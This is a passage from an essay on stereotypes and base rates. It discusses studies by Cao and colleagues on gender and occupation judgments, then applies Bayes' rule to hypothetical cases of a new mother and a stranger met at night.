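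The disapproval depended on the job. When participants were asked whether a man or a woman who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher, or whether a man or a woman who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter, at least a third chose the man. Participants rated people who made that choice close to neutral. Men make up a similar proportion of butchers and doctors, so base rates can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps people think it matters more who becomes a doctor.

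In the fourth study, the researchers asked participants for percentages instead. Each participant estimated how likely a man and a woman at the same hospital were to be the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate should have been.

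| | Man who performed surgery | Woman who performed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate that this person is the doctor | 68.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer that follows from participants' own figures | 87.7% | 72.2% |
| Answer that participants gave | 86.4% | 78.0% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that participants judged much as a Bayesian statistician would. But Bayesian reasoning would have produced a gap of 15.5 points between the man and the woman, and the actual gap was 8.4. Participants seem to have used the base rate and then moved their judgments about halfway back towards equality.

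Participants' first estimates were also far from the real figures. About two-thirds of American doctors are men, and roughly nine-tenths of nurses are women. If a randomly chosen doctor and nurse are a man and a woman, the odds that the man is the doctor are 2/3 × 9/10 to 1/3 × 1/10, or 18 to 1. Participants put the odds at only a little over 2 to 1.

In the fifth study, 348 people did both tasks. They first judged that a man who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was more likely to be the pilot than a woman who had (89.7% compared with 67.8%). They then read about the person who had made the same kind of judgment about doctors and gave that person an average rating of 3.29, below the midpoint of 4. Even the participants who gave the lowest ratings had judged the man more likely to be the pilot.

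Cao and colleagues offer a kinder explanation than hypocrisy. A sexist and a statistician could both say that the man is more likely to be the doctor, and participants may think there are more sexists than statisticians. If so, they inferred the speaker's attitudes from a single remark and a belief about what sort of person makes it, just as Ruth's colleagues inferred her thoughts from a silence. The researchers didn't test this explanation. Some participants may also have criticised the speaker because they thought only doctors perform surgery, in which case the claim was wrong.

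### An exhausted mother and a hostile stranger

An observer has good reason to predict that a woman with a three-week-old baby feels exhausted. Mothers of newborns tend to be exhausted because of their situation, so the observer can expect the pattern to hold for a mother in another town. A mistake usually does little harm, since a mother who slept well can turn down an offer of help.

The prediction can still do harm. A friend who hears the mother say "I'm exhausted" may think "of course you are" and miss signs of depression, the kind of distortion Puddifoot describes. A manager may leave her out of a project she wants because he assumes she is too tired. The prediction is as likely to be true at work as at home, but he has made a decision for her that she could have made herself.

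Suppose that someone walking home at night sees an unsmiling stranger from a group that many people distrust, and wonders whether he feels hostile towards her. Suppose also, in the stereotype's favour, that 2% of men from that group would feel hostile in this situation, compared with 1% of other men, and that a hostile man is three times as likely to be unsmiling as a man who isn't hostile. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that this stranger is hostile is then 5.8%, compared with 2.9% for an unsmiling man from another group.

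Knowing the man's group doubles the probability that he feels hostile, but predicting hostility would still be wrong about 94 times out of 100. Even if one group is more hostile than another, that doesn't make it reasonable to think that a particular member is hostile. The walker's best guess is that the man is thinking about something else.

She may answer that she doesn't need to believe he is hostile in order to cross the road, because an attack would be far worse than a needless detour. That is a fair argument about what to do. If crossing would prevent an attack, it is worthwhile at a 5.8% chance of hostility when an attack is more than about 16 times as bad as the harm of avoiding a harmless man, and at 2.9% when it is more than about 33 times as bad. If she thinks an attack is a hundred times worse, she should cross the road for any unsmiling man, whatever his group. His group changes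 what she should do only if she thinks an attack is between about 16 and 33 times as bad.

The harm to the stranger is also larger than one detour, because the walker is one of many people who avoid him. If he starts to expect it, he may look less friendly on the next street, and the next person may take his expression as evidence for the stereotype. Because the walker avoids him, she won't find out if she was wrong, whereas someone who offers a new mother help soon will.
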